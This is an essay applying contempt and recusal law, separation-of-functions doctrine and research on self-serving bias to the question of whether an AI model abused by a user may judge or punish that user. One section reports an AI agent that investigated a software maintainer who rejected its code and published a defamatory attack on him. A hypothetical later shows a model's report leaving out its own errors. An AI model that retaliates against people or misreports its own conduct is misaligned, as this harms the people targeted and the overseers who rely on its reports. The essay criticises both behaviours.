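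Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 42 (text in Justia's *Fed. R. Crim. P. 42*) governs criminal contempt in US federal courts. Normally the accused person receives notice of the charge and time to prepare a defence, and a separate lawyer prosecutes. If the contempt involved disrespect towards a judge or criticism of one, that judge may not preside unless the accused consents. The committee notes in Justia's *Rule 42* (2013) trace this disqualification partly to Chief Justice Taft's remarks in the US Supreme Court's *Cooke v. United States* (1925), a case about a lawyer's letter to a judge. Taft warned that a judge under personal attack might take revenge or might overcompensate by being too lenient, and bringing in another judge avoids both mistakes.

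Under the second procedure, a judge who personally saw or heard contempt in the courtroom may punish it summarily, meaning without notice or a trial, by signing an order that sets out the facts. This power applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the rules, so the insulted judge can use it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Contempt*, an archived guide for prosecutors, gives the maximum summary punishment as six months.

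Another page of the guide, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Direct Contempt*, gives two reasons for the shortcut. The judge may need to restore order, and a full hearing may waste time when the judge saw everything. A biased judge can't rely on the second reason, because bias may distort how the judge interprets what happened. But during the trial the need for order is enough by itself, so even a biased judge may punish immediately. After the trial, order no longer needs restoring, so a biased judge has to hand the case to a colleague.

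American law therefore lets an insulted judge jail someone, provided the judge does it during the trial, so it does not neatly separate the judge's powers of protection and punishment. This is a little strange, because the judge is likely to be angriest then. The US Supreme Court had recognized the problem in *Sacher v. United States* (1952), when it let a judge wait until the end of a trial to punish lawyers for contempt, so that he would not have to sentence them "while smarting under the irritation". In *Mayberry*, Justice Black refused to accept that the judge could have convicted Mayberry on the spot without a jury.

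European law seems stricter on this point. In 2001 a defence lawyer in Cyprus, Michalakis Kyprianou, accused the judges of passing notes while he questioned a witness. According to the Law Gazette's *Contempt Of Court*, the judges found this "deeply insulting", called for an "immediate and drastic" reaction and sentenced him to five days in prison. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Kyprianou v. Cyprus* (2005) that he had not had an impartial tribunal, because the judges he had offended were the ones who convicted him and because their language was so emphatic.

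The European approach is the better guide for AI. The need for order can justify removing someone from a courtroom, but it rarely justifies letting the insulted judge also choose the prison sentence. American courts accept much of this reasoning once the disruption is over. The Tenth Circuit (2018), a US appeals court, cancelled a contempt penalty against a man named Goheen because it was meant to punish him and the lower court had not provided the proper notice and prosecutor that such a penalty required.

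### Where the parallel fails

Removing Allen allowed his trial to continue, but when Claude ends a chat, it stops entirely. Most chats have no jury, witness or victim waiting for them to finish, so there is less need for order than in court. The user also loses far less than Allen, who missed part of a trial that could have sent him to prison for decades.

Courts' contempt power has checks that chat services lack. In *Sacher*, the justices reassured lawyers that they could appeal a summary contempt conviction on the facts and the law. A user whose chat Claude has ended has no right of appeal.

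The shortcut in Rule 42 also requires the judge to have witnessed the offence. In one case, Judge Duffan of Virginia's Court of Appeals explained that insulting words in a written motion would not qualify, because the lawyer, Debra Corcoran, had filed it outside the courtroom. Corcoran was entitled to a full proceeding before a different judge. An instance of Claude normally sees only one conversation. If the company wants to ban a user for abuse across thirty chats, the instance in the last chat will not have seen most of it.

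A human judge may calm down overnight, but a model's reaction does not fade in the same way, because the insults stay in the transcript. The model is much easier to replace, however. Taft conceded that another judge might not always be available, whereas a company can have a fresh instance read the transcript within seconds. The company can therefore hardly claim that it had no time to find another judge, though whether the new instance is independent enough is a separate question.

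### How far the target model may go

The table compares seven responses to the abuse of a model, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Purpose | Duration | Can anyone undo it? | Does it need a finding of fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request | To avoid taking part | One reply | Yes, the user can ask again | No |
| Warning the user | To change what happens next | One message | Yes, with an apology | Only a tentative one |
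| Ending a chat | To stop the exchange | The rest of that chat | Mostly, as the user can start again | Disputed |
| Limiting a user | Prevention or punishment | Hours to months | Yes, except for the lost time | Usually |
| Banning an account | Mostly punishment, with some prevention | Indefinite | Only if the company agrees | Yes |
| Reporting to authorities | To protect others or start a prosecution | Outside the company's control | Hardly ever | No, suspicion may be enough |
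| Publishing an accusation | To shame or put pressure on someone | Potentially permanent | Hardly ever | Yes |

On this reading, the target model's own authority should stop at ending the chat. A mistake up to that point wastes a few minutes of the user's time and causes some irritation. Mistakes in any further action do more harm and are hard to correct, and there is usually time for somebody else to decide. The target model can still provide the transcript, just as an insulted judge can describe what happened without trying the case.

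Restricting a user's access is the most difficult case. Suppose someone resumes their insults in a new chat within seconds of each closure, ten times in a row. A one-hour pause would stop this and is short enough to count as a protective measure. But it would also lock the user out of unrelated work, and possibly no single instance has seen the whole pattern. The pause is therefore better imposed by a fixed rule, or by a person who can see the account's activity, than by the instance that received the latest insult.

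A report to the authorities can protect someone, but it can't be taken back. Anthropic has committed to telling the relevant authorities when it detects sexual material about children, or when a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. The possible victim in those cases is a child, not Claude, so the rule against judging your own case is not the main concern. By contrast, it is hard to see what the police would do with a report that someone had been cruel to a chatbot.

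A company could undermine this limit without noticing, for example by automatically banning anyone after five ended chats. The target model would then in effect be imposing the ban. Anthropic avoids a similar mistake with the automatic safeguards that block some of Claude's outputs, because under its policy a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Likewise, ended chats may be a reason for someone to look at the account, but they should not count as proof of a violation.

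The target model needs less supervision when it decides in the user's favour. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for some uses of Claude in sensitive areas. Where the law permits, a business can pay an insurance claim on Claude's recommendation without human review, but a person must review a rejection. A target model could likewise forgive an insult or withdraw a warning by itself. It might be too forgiving, as Taft feared judges would be, but the user would have no grounds for complaint.

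### The objection that ending a chat is already a judgment

Some people will object that this is too lenient on the target model. Claude can't end a chat for abuse without first deciding that the user was abusive, and a user who sees the closing notice will probably take it as an accusation. These critics will argue that if nobody may judge their own case, it shouldn't matter that the penalty is small, since an English judge must step aside over even a tiny financial interest.

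The objection is right that ending a chat involves judgment. Allen's judge also had to decide that Allen was disrupting the trial, but he did not have to decide how blameworthy Allen was or what he deserved. Similarly, an AI can judge that an exchange is unproductive without judging that the user is a cruel person. Anthropic's instructions, which make ending a chat a last resort, mainly require a judgment about the exchange.

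The ban on "needless" cruelty makes it harder to separate stopping abuse from punishing it. To decide whether cruelty is needless, Claude has to consider why the user is being cruel, which comes close to finding the user at fault. So it is more defensible for Claude to end a chat because the conversation has become hopeless than because the user broke the rule. It would also help if the closing notice did not accuse the user. Claude would still be judging a matter in which it has an interest, but the decision would have few consequences for the user.

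### Whether abusing a model harms anyone

One of the two main defences of letting a model end abusive chats is that models may have welfare. On this view, ending a chat is worthwhile if the expected harm to the model from continued abuse is greater than the user's loss. A user loses very little when a single chat ends, so even a low probability of harm may be enough. This is roughly Anthropic's reasoning.

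Bans are harder to justify by this calculation. A ban might prevent more abuse, but *c* is now the loss of an account, possibly with months of work in it. Users whom the model misjudged would lose their accounts too.

Sceptics answer that nobody is harmed, because *p* is zero or so close to it that no policy should depend on it. They think a model that produces distressed text is imitating the human writing it learned from, so closing the chat inconveniences a paying customer for no benefit. They can also object that if we assume a large enough *h*, the formula would oblige us to protect characters in video games, even with a minuscule *p*.

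That last argument is a good reason not to accept burdensome precautions based on a guess, but a weaker reason to reject a precaution that imposes almost no burden. The sceptics' main claim is harder to assess, because Claude's tendency to leave abusive conversations fits either view.

The other defence is that a company may keep its service orderly whether or not the model can suffer. Contempt law works the same way. In *Offutt*, the Supreme Court described a judge's power to punish contempt as "wholly unrelated to his personal sensibilities, be they tender or rugged". A judge could therefore remove a defendant like Allen even if the insults did not bother the judge.

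But this defence explains only part of Anthropic's rule. Someone who spends an evening insulting Claude in a private chat wastes some computing power and disrupts very little else. A polite request to write the same word two thousand times may waste just as much. Anthropic forbids cruelty to Claude but not tedious requests, so it must be concerned with more than keeping the service orderly.

Neither defence supports giving the abused model more power than it needs to end the chat. If abuse harms Claude, Claude is an injured party with a stake in the punishment, which is a reason to let someone else decide it. If abuse only disrupts good order, ending the chat is usually enough to restore it.

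### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh because he had rejected its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that AI tools had flooded the project with poor contributions, so the maintainers required a human who understood the code to be involved in each one.

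The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. It proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The change responded to a task that the project had labelled a "good first issue", according to Willison (2026). The agent's blog post about the work, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), was calm. The agent had first replaced a function in 52 places, which broke the automated tests, then cut the change to nine replacements. It planned to wait for a review.

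Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the task was for human contributors. The agent described what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (2026). It searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, using commands labeled "Research the target", and found that the project had accepted a change of his that made some code 25 percent faster. Its own change was 36 percent faster, so it accused him of hypocrisy. It then published an attack of about 1,100 words that blamed his decision on prejudice and insecurity, and posted a link to it under the closed proposal. According to Shambaugh, the agent also presented invented details as facts and used personal information it had found online.

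The agent later apologized, but the attack stayed online. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", as The Decoder reported in *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In an account that Shambaugh later posted, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. They had supervised the agent very little, often sending it messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". After people reacted badly to the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for six more days.

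The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down" if it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

It is uncertain how much of this the agent did without direction. In another post, Shambaugh reported that the account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours, day and night, and had published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence about the attack itself, which took only an hour or two. Shambaugh acknowledged in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* that somebody could have steered the agent part of the time. He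 estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that humans had posed as agents elsewhere.

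If the operator's account is true, one system was complainant, judge and enforcer in a dispute over its own rejected work. It gathered the evidence, decided what Shambaugh's motives were and carried out the punishment, and nobody else had to agree at any stage. The attack could not have been protective, because Shambaugh had already closed the proposal and was doing nothing to the agent that it needed to stop.

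The agent considered asking someone else to decide. Its list of next steps included an appeal to the matplotlib maintainers if the "gatekeeping" continued, but it wrote the list after publishing the attack.

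## Separating investigation, decision and enforcement

Separation of functions means giving investigation, adjudication and enforcement to different people or systems. The simplest version is an approval step, but an approver adds little if the investigator controls everything the approver sees. Suppose the AI agent MJ Rathbun had needed a person's approval before publishing its attack on Scott Shambaugh. That person would have read a draft based on evidence the agent had found, selected and interpreted, and would have had little basis for refusing unless they read the matplotlib discussion themselves.

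### Why investigators make poor judges

Michigan law once let a judge act as a "one-man grand jury", who could summon witnesses and question them in secret about suspected crimes. In 1954 one of these judges was investigating gambling and police bribery in Detroit. He decided that a policeman named Murchison had lied to him, and another witness, White, refused to answer without a lawyer. The judge charged both men with contempt, tried them himself in open court, and convicted and sentenced them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed both convictions by six votes to three (*In re Murchison*, 1955).

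Both men had lawyers and a public hearing. At White's trial, however, the judge remarked that the record did not show White's "almost insolent" attitude in the secret session. When White's lawyer objected, the judge replied that this wouldn't appear on the record but "would be very evident to the court". The judge was now acting as a witness while also deciding whether his own account was right. White had no effective way to answer, because he could hardly cross-examine the judge and no member of the public had been in the room to contradict him.

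The majority thought that a judge who brings the charges will have some of a prosecutor's zeal, and the judge in this case seems to have had it. When Murchison's lawyer asked for a two-day delay, the judge wanted advance notice of any alibi so that "we could do some checking and investigating ourselves".

The dissenters replied that courts already let a judge punish contempt committed in front of him in open court, and that such a judge is just as interested in a conviction. This is a good point about motive, but private knowledge is less of a problem in open court because other people there can dispute what the judge says he saw.

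Investigators can also become attached to their theory of a case. In the 1980s Ronald Castille, the district attorney of Philadelphia, approved a request to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams for murder, and a jury sentenced Williams to death. In 2012 a Philadelphia judge stayed the execution after finding that the trial prosecutor had suppressed evidence that could have helped Williams. The state asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to reverse that decision. Castille, who was by then the court's chief justice, refused to step aside without giving reasons and joined the ruling that reinstated the death sentence.

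The US Supreme Court ruled for Williams by five votes to three, according to the ABA Journal's *DA-turned-justice violated due process by refusing to recuse in inmate's appeal*. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) gives the test as whether the judge earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the defendant's case. To rule for Williams, Castille would have had to accept that his own office had won the death sentence unfairly, which even an honest official with no money at stake might find hard.

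The case also shows how much power comes with assembling the record. Even impartial jurors can't weigh evidence that a prosecutor has withheld. One person's influence on a decision is also hard to trace afterwards. The Court ordered a new hearing without asking whether Castille's vote had been decisive, because judges deliberate in private and he might have persuaded his colleagues.

Once a language model has written that a user is abusive, it computes everything it writes afterward from text that includes that sentence. This might make it stick to its first verdict. Experiments would have to show whether it does, but a reviewer who starts without that sentence avoids the risk.

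### How much separation the law requires

In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the same officials may sometimes investigate a case and then decide it. It rejected a reading of *Murchison*, decided twenty years earlier, that would always forbid this. Wisconsin's medical examining board had investigated Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee, over claims that he had practised under another name, let an unlicensed doctor operate at his clinic and split fees. The same board members planned a further hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the justices held that it should have gone ahead.

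In Withrow v. Larkin, the justices pointed out that judges find probable cause that someone committed a crime, issue the arrest warrant, and then preside at that person's trial. Deciding that there is enough evidence to bring a charge is different from deciding that the charge is true. The justices also presumed that officials are honest, so anyone who objects has to show more than that the same people held both roles. Larkin's lawyer had attended the investigative hearings and knew what evidence the members had heard, which helped the board.

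*Withrow* gives less support than one might expect for letting a model judge a user who abused it. The Court's examples of situations in which bias is too likely to tolerate include an adjudicator with money at stake and one who has been "the target of personal abuse or criticism" from a party. The Court also distinguished the case from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), in which a school board had dismissed a teacher for publicly criticizing it. That board was the victim of the criticism, the prosecutor and the body that found the facts. A target model that reports a user, judges the report and recommends a ban would be in almost exactly the same position. The Court never ruled on whether the school board could hold all three roles, because the teacher had not raised that objection in the state proceedings.

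The rule for appeals is stricter. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Withrow* that when the law requires review of an initial decision, as it does for some parole decisions, someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct it. This rule did not apply to the board in Larkin's case, which was never asked to review its own earlier decisions.

While the court case was still going on, the Wisconsin board began assigning each new case to one member for investigation and keeping the other members out of that work. It did not need a new institution to do this, which suggests that a small organization can separate these functions with fairly few extra resources.

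Congress required something similar of most US federal agencies in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized in 1950 that one of the Act's main aims was to reduce the harm done by making one person both prosecutor and judge. Under section 554(d) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help decide that case or a factually related one, or advise on the decision, "except as witness or counsel in public proceedings". The employee who presides over the hearing may not work under an investigator's direction, or consult anyone about a disputed fact without giving all parties notice and a chance to take part.

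Investigators can therefore still tell the decider everything they know. They have to do it in the open, where the accused person can answer.

Some agencies extend the ban to staff who tried to settle the dispute. *Separation of functions*, a housing and urban development rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, does this for the proceedings it covers. Claude is in a similar position to those staff when it tries to redirect an abusive user. If the attempt fails, Claude may not be the best judge of who was to blame for the failure.

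*Separation of Functions* (1984) explains that the Act restricts only employees below the agency heads. The commissioners who run an agency can therefore approve a complaint and later decide whether it was right. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* describes the constitutionality of such arrangements as the accepted view for decades, largely because of *Withrow*.

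US agencies can still both investigate and decide many kinds of case after two recent Supreme Court rulings. In *Axon v. FTC* (2023), the company that makes Taser weapons argued that the Federal Trade Commission could not lawfully act as both its prosecutor and its judge. The Court held only that Axon could take this argument straight to a federal trial court, without first going through the whole agency proceeding. It did not decide whether the argument was correct. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud have a right to a jury when the agency seeks civil penalties. The agency must now seek those penalties in court, which moves an important group of cases to an outside decider. But the ruling rested on the right to a jury, and the Court did not overrule *Withrow*. The rulings do not show how often agencies favour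 themselves in the cases they still decide.

### Who does what at Anthropic

This law doesn't bind a company deciding whether to close an account, but the company still has to assign the same jobs. The table shows the stages of a complaint of cruelty to Claude, from the first sign of trouble to the appeal.

| Job | Who does it under Anthropic's published policy | What Anthropic does not disclose | What can go wrong if the target model does it |
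|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The Safeguards Team's monitoring; Claude within a chat | Whether an ended chat prompts a look at the account | It flags harsh criticism, or misses abuse it has learned to tolerate |
| Assembling the record | Not stated | Whether the decider gets whole chats, extracts or a summary | It leaves out its own mistakes |
| The finding | Claude, for ending a chat; Anthropic, for action on an account | Whether a person or a program decides | It rules on its own conduct as well as the user's |
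| Choice of sanction | Anthropic, which may warn, throttle, limit, suspend or terminate | Which violations lead to which penalty | It punishes too heavily, or too lightly to avoid seeming vengeful |
| Execution | Claude closes the chat; Anthropic restricts the account | Whether software imposes some penalties automatically | Nobody is left who could refuse to carry out a bad decision |
| Appeal | Anthropic, for banned accounts | Who reviews, and whether they took part in the ban | It defends its first decision |

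The column on disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic does any of these jobs badly. A company may have good reason to keep some details private, since people who want to evade detection would also read them. But that reason applies mainly to details about detection, because telling users whether a different person hears their appeal would not help anyone evade it.

Some kinds of detection don't require the target model. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). In 12,614 of them, software had matched an upload against known abuse images, and a separate machine-learning classifier accounted for another 2,018. Cruelty to a model is harder to detect this way because there is no database of known insults to match. A person or system has to read the conversation,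 but it doesn't have to be the model that was insulted.

Anthropic has also lowered its stated threshold for acting against a user. Under the version of the policy that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded in April, the company could restrict access if it "learn[ed]" that someone had violated the rules. Under the current version, it need only "suspect" that someone may have. Suspicion is a sensible basis for a warning or a short pause, which are now among the listed responses, but the policy also allows Anthropic to terminate an account on suspicion. In *Withrow*, the justices accepted one board in both roles partly because a charge and a final finding have different purposes, and the board had scheduled a separate hearing, with evidence from both sides, before deciding whether to suspend Larkin's licence. Anthropic may well require more evidence in practice before it bans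 someone, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Just over a tenth of appeals succeeded, which is reasonable evidence that the review is more than a formality. The success rate is not much evidence of how many bans were wrong, because only about one ban in thirty led to an appeal. Many of the other accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones. Anthropic does not break the figures down by rule, and they predate the rule against cruelty to models.

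### One chat, two designs

Suppose a bookkeeper spends an afternoon with Claude on a payroll spreadsheet. Claude says three times that it has fixed a formula, but the formula still fails each time. After about seventy messages the bookkeeper becomes nasty, and the last thirty messages are almost all insults. Among them, the bookkeeper remarks that Claude may work better when shouted at. Claude asks the bookkeeper four times to return to the spreadsheet, then ends the chat. Somebody now has to decide whether this was sustained and needless cruelty, and what should happen to the account.

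Claude, the target of the abuse, writes a short report for the decider. It reports that the user sent thirty abusive messages with no apparent purpose and that it tried four times to redirect the conversation, and it recommends that Anthropic ban the account.

The claims about the thirty messages and the four attempts are true. The claim about purpose is an opinion, and the remark about shouting is some evidence against it, though not strong. The report does not mention the broken formula. Claude may not have hidden it deliberately, because a summary of a user's abuse naturally concentrates on what the user did. The decider could ask for the full chat but has little reason to. They also start from a ban, so even a lenient decider may feel generous in choosing a month's suspension. If the bookkeeper appeals and the reviewer reads the same report, the appeal adds very little.

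Claude, the target model, may only flag the chat, which it does by sending a signal with no text attached. Ordinary software then sends the complete conversation, including its timestamps and files, to the decider and invites the bookkeeper to comment.

The decider can now see the three failed repairs and the order in which things went wrong. They can also see whether Claude apologized for the errors or kept insisting that the formula worked, and whether its attempts at redirection were any good. They may still decide that the bookkeeper broke the rule, since thirty insults are a lot and the shouting experiment is a weak excuse, but a warning now seems much more fitting than a ban.

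The difference between the designs is larger for a chat than it would be for a meeting. The judge in *Murchison* relied on an impression of White's manner that a transcript could not have captured. A typed conversation has no tone of voice to remember, so almost everything Claude knows about the dispute is already on the record. The first design wastes that advantage. A few exceptions may be missing from the record, such as Claude's hidden reasoning, its memory of earlier chats, or instructions from a business customer that the user never saw. If any of these influenced the flag, they belong in the file too, and the bookkeeper should be able to respond to them as far as confidentiality allows.

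Claude could still serve as a witness, much as an investigator can under section 554(d). The decider might ask which messages led it to flag the chat. Claude's account of its own motives would be weak evidence, but Claude can point to particular passages for the decider to check. Its answer should go into the file so that the bookkeeper can dispute it. Claude should not discuss the case with the decider privately or suggest a penalty.

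The decider sees only the chats that Claude flagged and knows that Claude objected to them, which could bias the decision. One remedy is to mix in some chats that Claude did not flag, without telling the decider which they are. If the decider found as much cruelty in those, Claude's flags would be a poor indicator of cruelty.

The time needed to read whole conversations should be manageable, because nobody is proposing this for spam accounts and a rule that Anthropic reserves for extreme cases should produce far fewer disputes. At five minutes each, the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 would have taken 950,000 hours, or around a thousand people working full time for half a year. Privacy is a more serious worry. The payroll file contains other people's salaries, which the decider doesn't need to see, so the software should mask them where it can.

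Some cases will be too long for anyone to read in full, such as a complaint about thirty separate chats. The decider will then need a summary, but someone other than the target model should write it and link each claim to the original text. (Who that should be is a question about independence, and it has no simple answer.)

Anthropic's rules for customers underrate this problem. They require human review before a customer disciplines a worker on Claude's recommendation, but they exempt internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. Although this exemption is convenient and often harmless, the bookkeeper's case shows how a summary can largely settle a decision that a person formally makes.

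### What developers tell their models about acting against users

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) allows Claude to set boundaries with people who insult or abuse it, but does not give it a general role in policing users. If Claude objects to what someone is doing, Anthropic wants it to decline to take part and not to try to control the outcome by other means. The company accepts that it could in principle be right for Claude to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, but for now it wants Claude to more or less rule this out. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling unauthorized reports from an AI.

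Claude may report a concern through a channel that an authorized person has set up for that kind of concern. This would include a flag to the Safeguards Team but not an email to the bookkeeper's employer.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, leads to a similar result. A late 2025 version bars models from pursuing goals of their own beyond their instructions, including enforcing law or morality through whistleblowing or vigilantism. A model that punished a rude user on its own initiative would be doing roughly this kind of enforcement.

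Both companies still report some users to outside bodies themselves. Anthropic, for example, makes child-safety reports. OpenAI explained in August 2025 that when users seem to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who can ban an account or refer an imminent threat to the police. Software detects the possible threats, and the reviewers decide how to respond.

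Written instructions alone are a fairly weak safeguard, because developers use them to shape a model's behaviour in training, which does not always work as intended. It is safer not to connect the target model to tools for suspending accounts or contacting the authorities. The business that builds a product on the model often makes that choice. Anthropic's Usage Policy requires customers to ensure that the agents they deploy follow the rules, including when those agents act through connected systems. A company that let its customer-service bot close the accounts of people who insulted it would be responsible for how the bot used that power.

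## Evidence from people who judge with a stake

Recusal rules rest on beliefs about how people behave when they have something to gain or lose. Locke expected self-love to distort their verdicts and anger to distort their punishments, but he had no data. Researchers have since collected some, and it supports parts of his prediction better than others.

A judge with a stake can be biased because they took a side (even if a coin toss decided which), because they were the victim, or because they depend on one of the parties for money or for the job itself. Claude could in principle have all three biases when judging a user who has insulted it, since it wrote one side of the conversation, received the insults and depends on Anthropic for its position.

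### Taking a side

In a 1954 study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a bad-tempered football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Students from each university counted more fouls by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. But the students had not been assigned to their universities at random, and later researchers wanted to know whether people would also favor a side that meant nothing to them.

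*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on how having a stake in a dispute affects people's judgment of it. Most of them used the same lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision in Texas. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff or the defendant and gave everyone the same 27 pages of testimony and other evidence. Participants guessed what a judge had awarded, with a small reward for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as the defendants'.

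The first of these experiments, in 1993, involved 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, the plaintiffs guessed $14,527 more than the defendants, a difference of almost half the $30,560 award. The paper adds that the "judge" was a litigation expert who had put a value on the case. This makes little difference to the result, because both sides were guessing the same number.

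A 1995 experiment, described in Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), used the same file but varied when participants learned their role. Half knew their side before they read the file, while the others read it and made their estimates before learning theirs. About 28 percent of the pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. Everyone knew their role by the time they negotiated, so the difference probably came from how they had read the evidence.

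This result has not held up very well. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller. Hippel and Hoeppner also combined the old and new data in a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses explain the results, and found more support for no effect than for an effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous given these findings.

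Stark and Milyavsky's own study is larger and more informative. They gave an updated version of the file to 468 students at 12 American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. Among students given no help correcting their bias, the plaintiff's lawyers predicted an award $8,172 higher than the defendant's lawyers did. This gap is about 18 percent of the award in the updated file, compared with 48 percent in 1993, and could fairly easily be due to chance. But when the students judged what settlement would be fair, the gap was $16,351, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

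So the students could predict a neutral person's decision reasonably well and still disagree about what was right. That disagreement matters more to the question of who should judge, because an adjudicator has to decide what is right rather than predict what someone else would decide. Whether cruelty is "needless" is also closer to a question of fairness than to a prediction.

Babcock and Loewenstein also review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to choose comparable districts that favoured its own case. Autor points out that the study was not an experiment and that negotiators may have named those districts for tactical reasons.

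### Whether people can correct for it

In the research that Babcock and Loewenstein review, telling people about the bias had no effect on its size or on how often they settled. People who had been warned expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked better. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and had half of them make such a list before guessing the award. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $21,783 without the list and $4,676 with it. The share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent.

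Those figures are rough because they come from only 49 pairs. Stark and Milyavsky found that a similar exercise removed the gap in predictions but left a gap of $15,684 in what students thought was fair. They also cite a study of practising lawyers in which listing weaknesses did not reduce overconfidence about real cases. The researchers in that study suggested that lawyers may resist correction more when they have invested more in the outcome.

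Rewards for accuracy have not helped much either. In another experiment that Stark and Milyavsky cite, students played prosecutors or defence lawyers and could earn 100 euros for predicting the court's ruling correctly, but the money did not reduce their bias. This result would be expected if people sincerely believe their biased estimates, because they have no reason to change an answer they think is correct.

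### Auditors and hired advisers

Professionals might do better, since impartiality is part of their training. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested 139 auditors from one of the four big American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that they had been hired by the company whose accounts they were checking, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor.

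The auditors approved the company's accounts 29 percent of the time when they worked for the company and 21 percent when they worked for the investor. The difference is modest, but it took very little to produce it, since nobody met a client or had to justify an opinion. The auditors also had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

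The second experiment involved 112 people from Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, in groups of four. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and all four received the same information about a company. The agents first advised their clients openly, then gave the experimenter a private valuation, which they were told to make as impartial as they could. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the valuation given by a panel of eight professors.

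The professors valued the company at $14 million. The buyers' agents privately valued it at $9.8 million on average, and the sellers' agents at $17.6 million. When the researchers asked how much their role had changed their valuation, the buyers' agents admitted to about $130,000 and the sellers' agents to about $890,000. Together, the two groups acknowledged roughly $1 million of the almost $8 million gap between their valuations.

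The agents therefore knew they might be biased but badly underestimated how much. They were also poor at telling when they were right. In a third experiment with a similar design, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25 percent were correct.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could win future business from the client. This made no significant difference to their private valuations, and even the agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, and the sums were a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It is better evidence that a role can bias people even without a financial incentive to favour their client.

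One possible explanation is that the agents had already argued for their client. Having thought of reasons why the company was cheap, they could recall those reasons more easily than opposing ones, and changing their minds would have made their earlier advice look insincere. Real auditors are in this position for years. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

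### Expecting guilt

A person's role can also affect the evidence that others later see. Autor describes an experiment by the psychologist Saul Kassin and two colleagues, in which people played detectives investigating the theft of $100. The researchers told some of them that 80 percent of suspects were guilty and others that 20 percent were. Other people then listened to recordings of the interviews and judged 40 percent of the suspects guilty when the detective had expected guilt, and 30 percent when the detective had expected innocence.

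That difference was only marginally significant, and the detectives had an expectation but no stake. Still, it suggests a weakness in handing a transcript to an outsider, because Claude's early suspicion of a user may help provoke the insults that the outsider later reads.

### Victims and bystanders

None of these experiments involved anyone who had been wronged. Economists in Zurich tested how much being wronged matters by letting students spend points to punish each other. In the basic game, one player has 100 points and may give up to half of them to a second player, who has none. A third player watches and has 50 points to spend on punishing the first player, who loses three points for each one spent. The players were anonymous and would not meet again, so the third player gained nothing by punishing.

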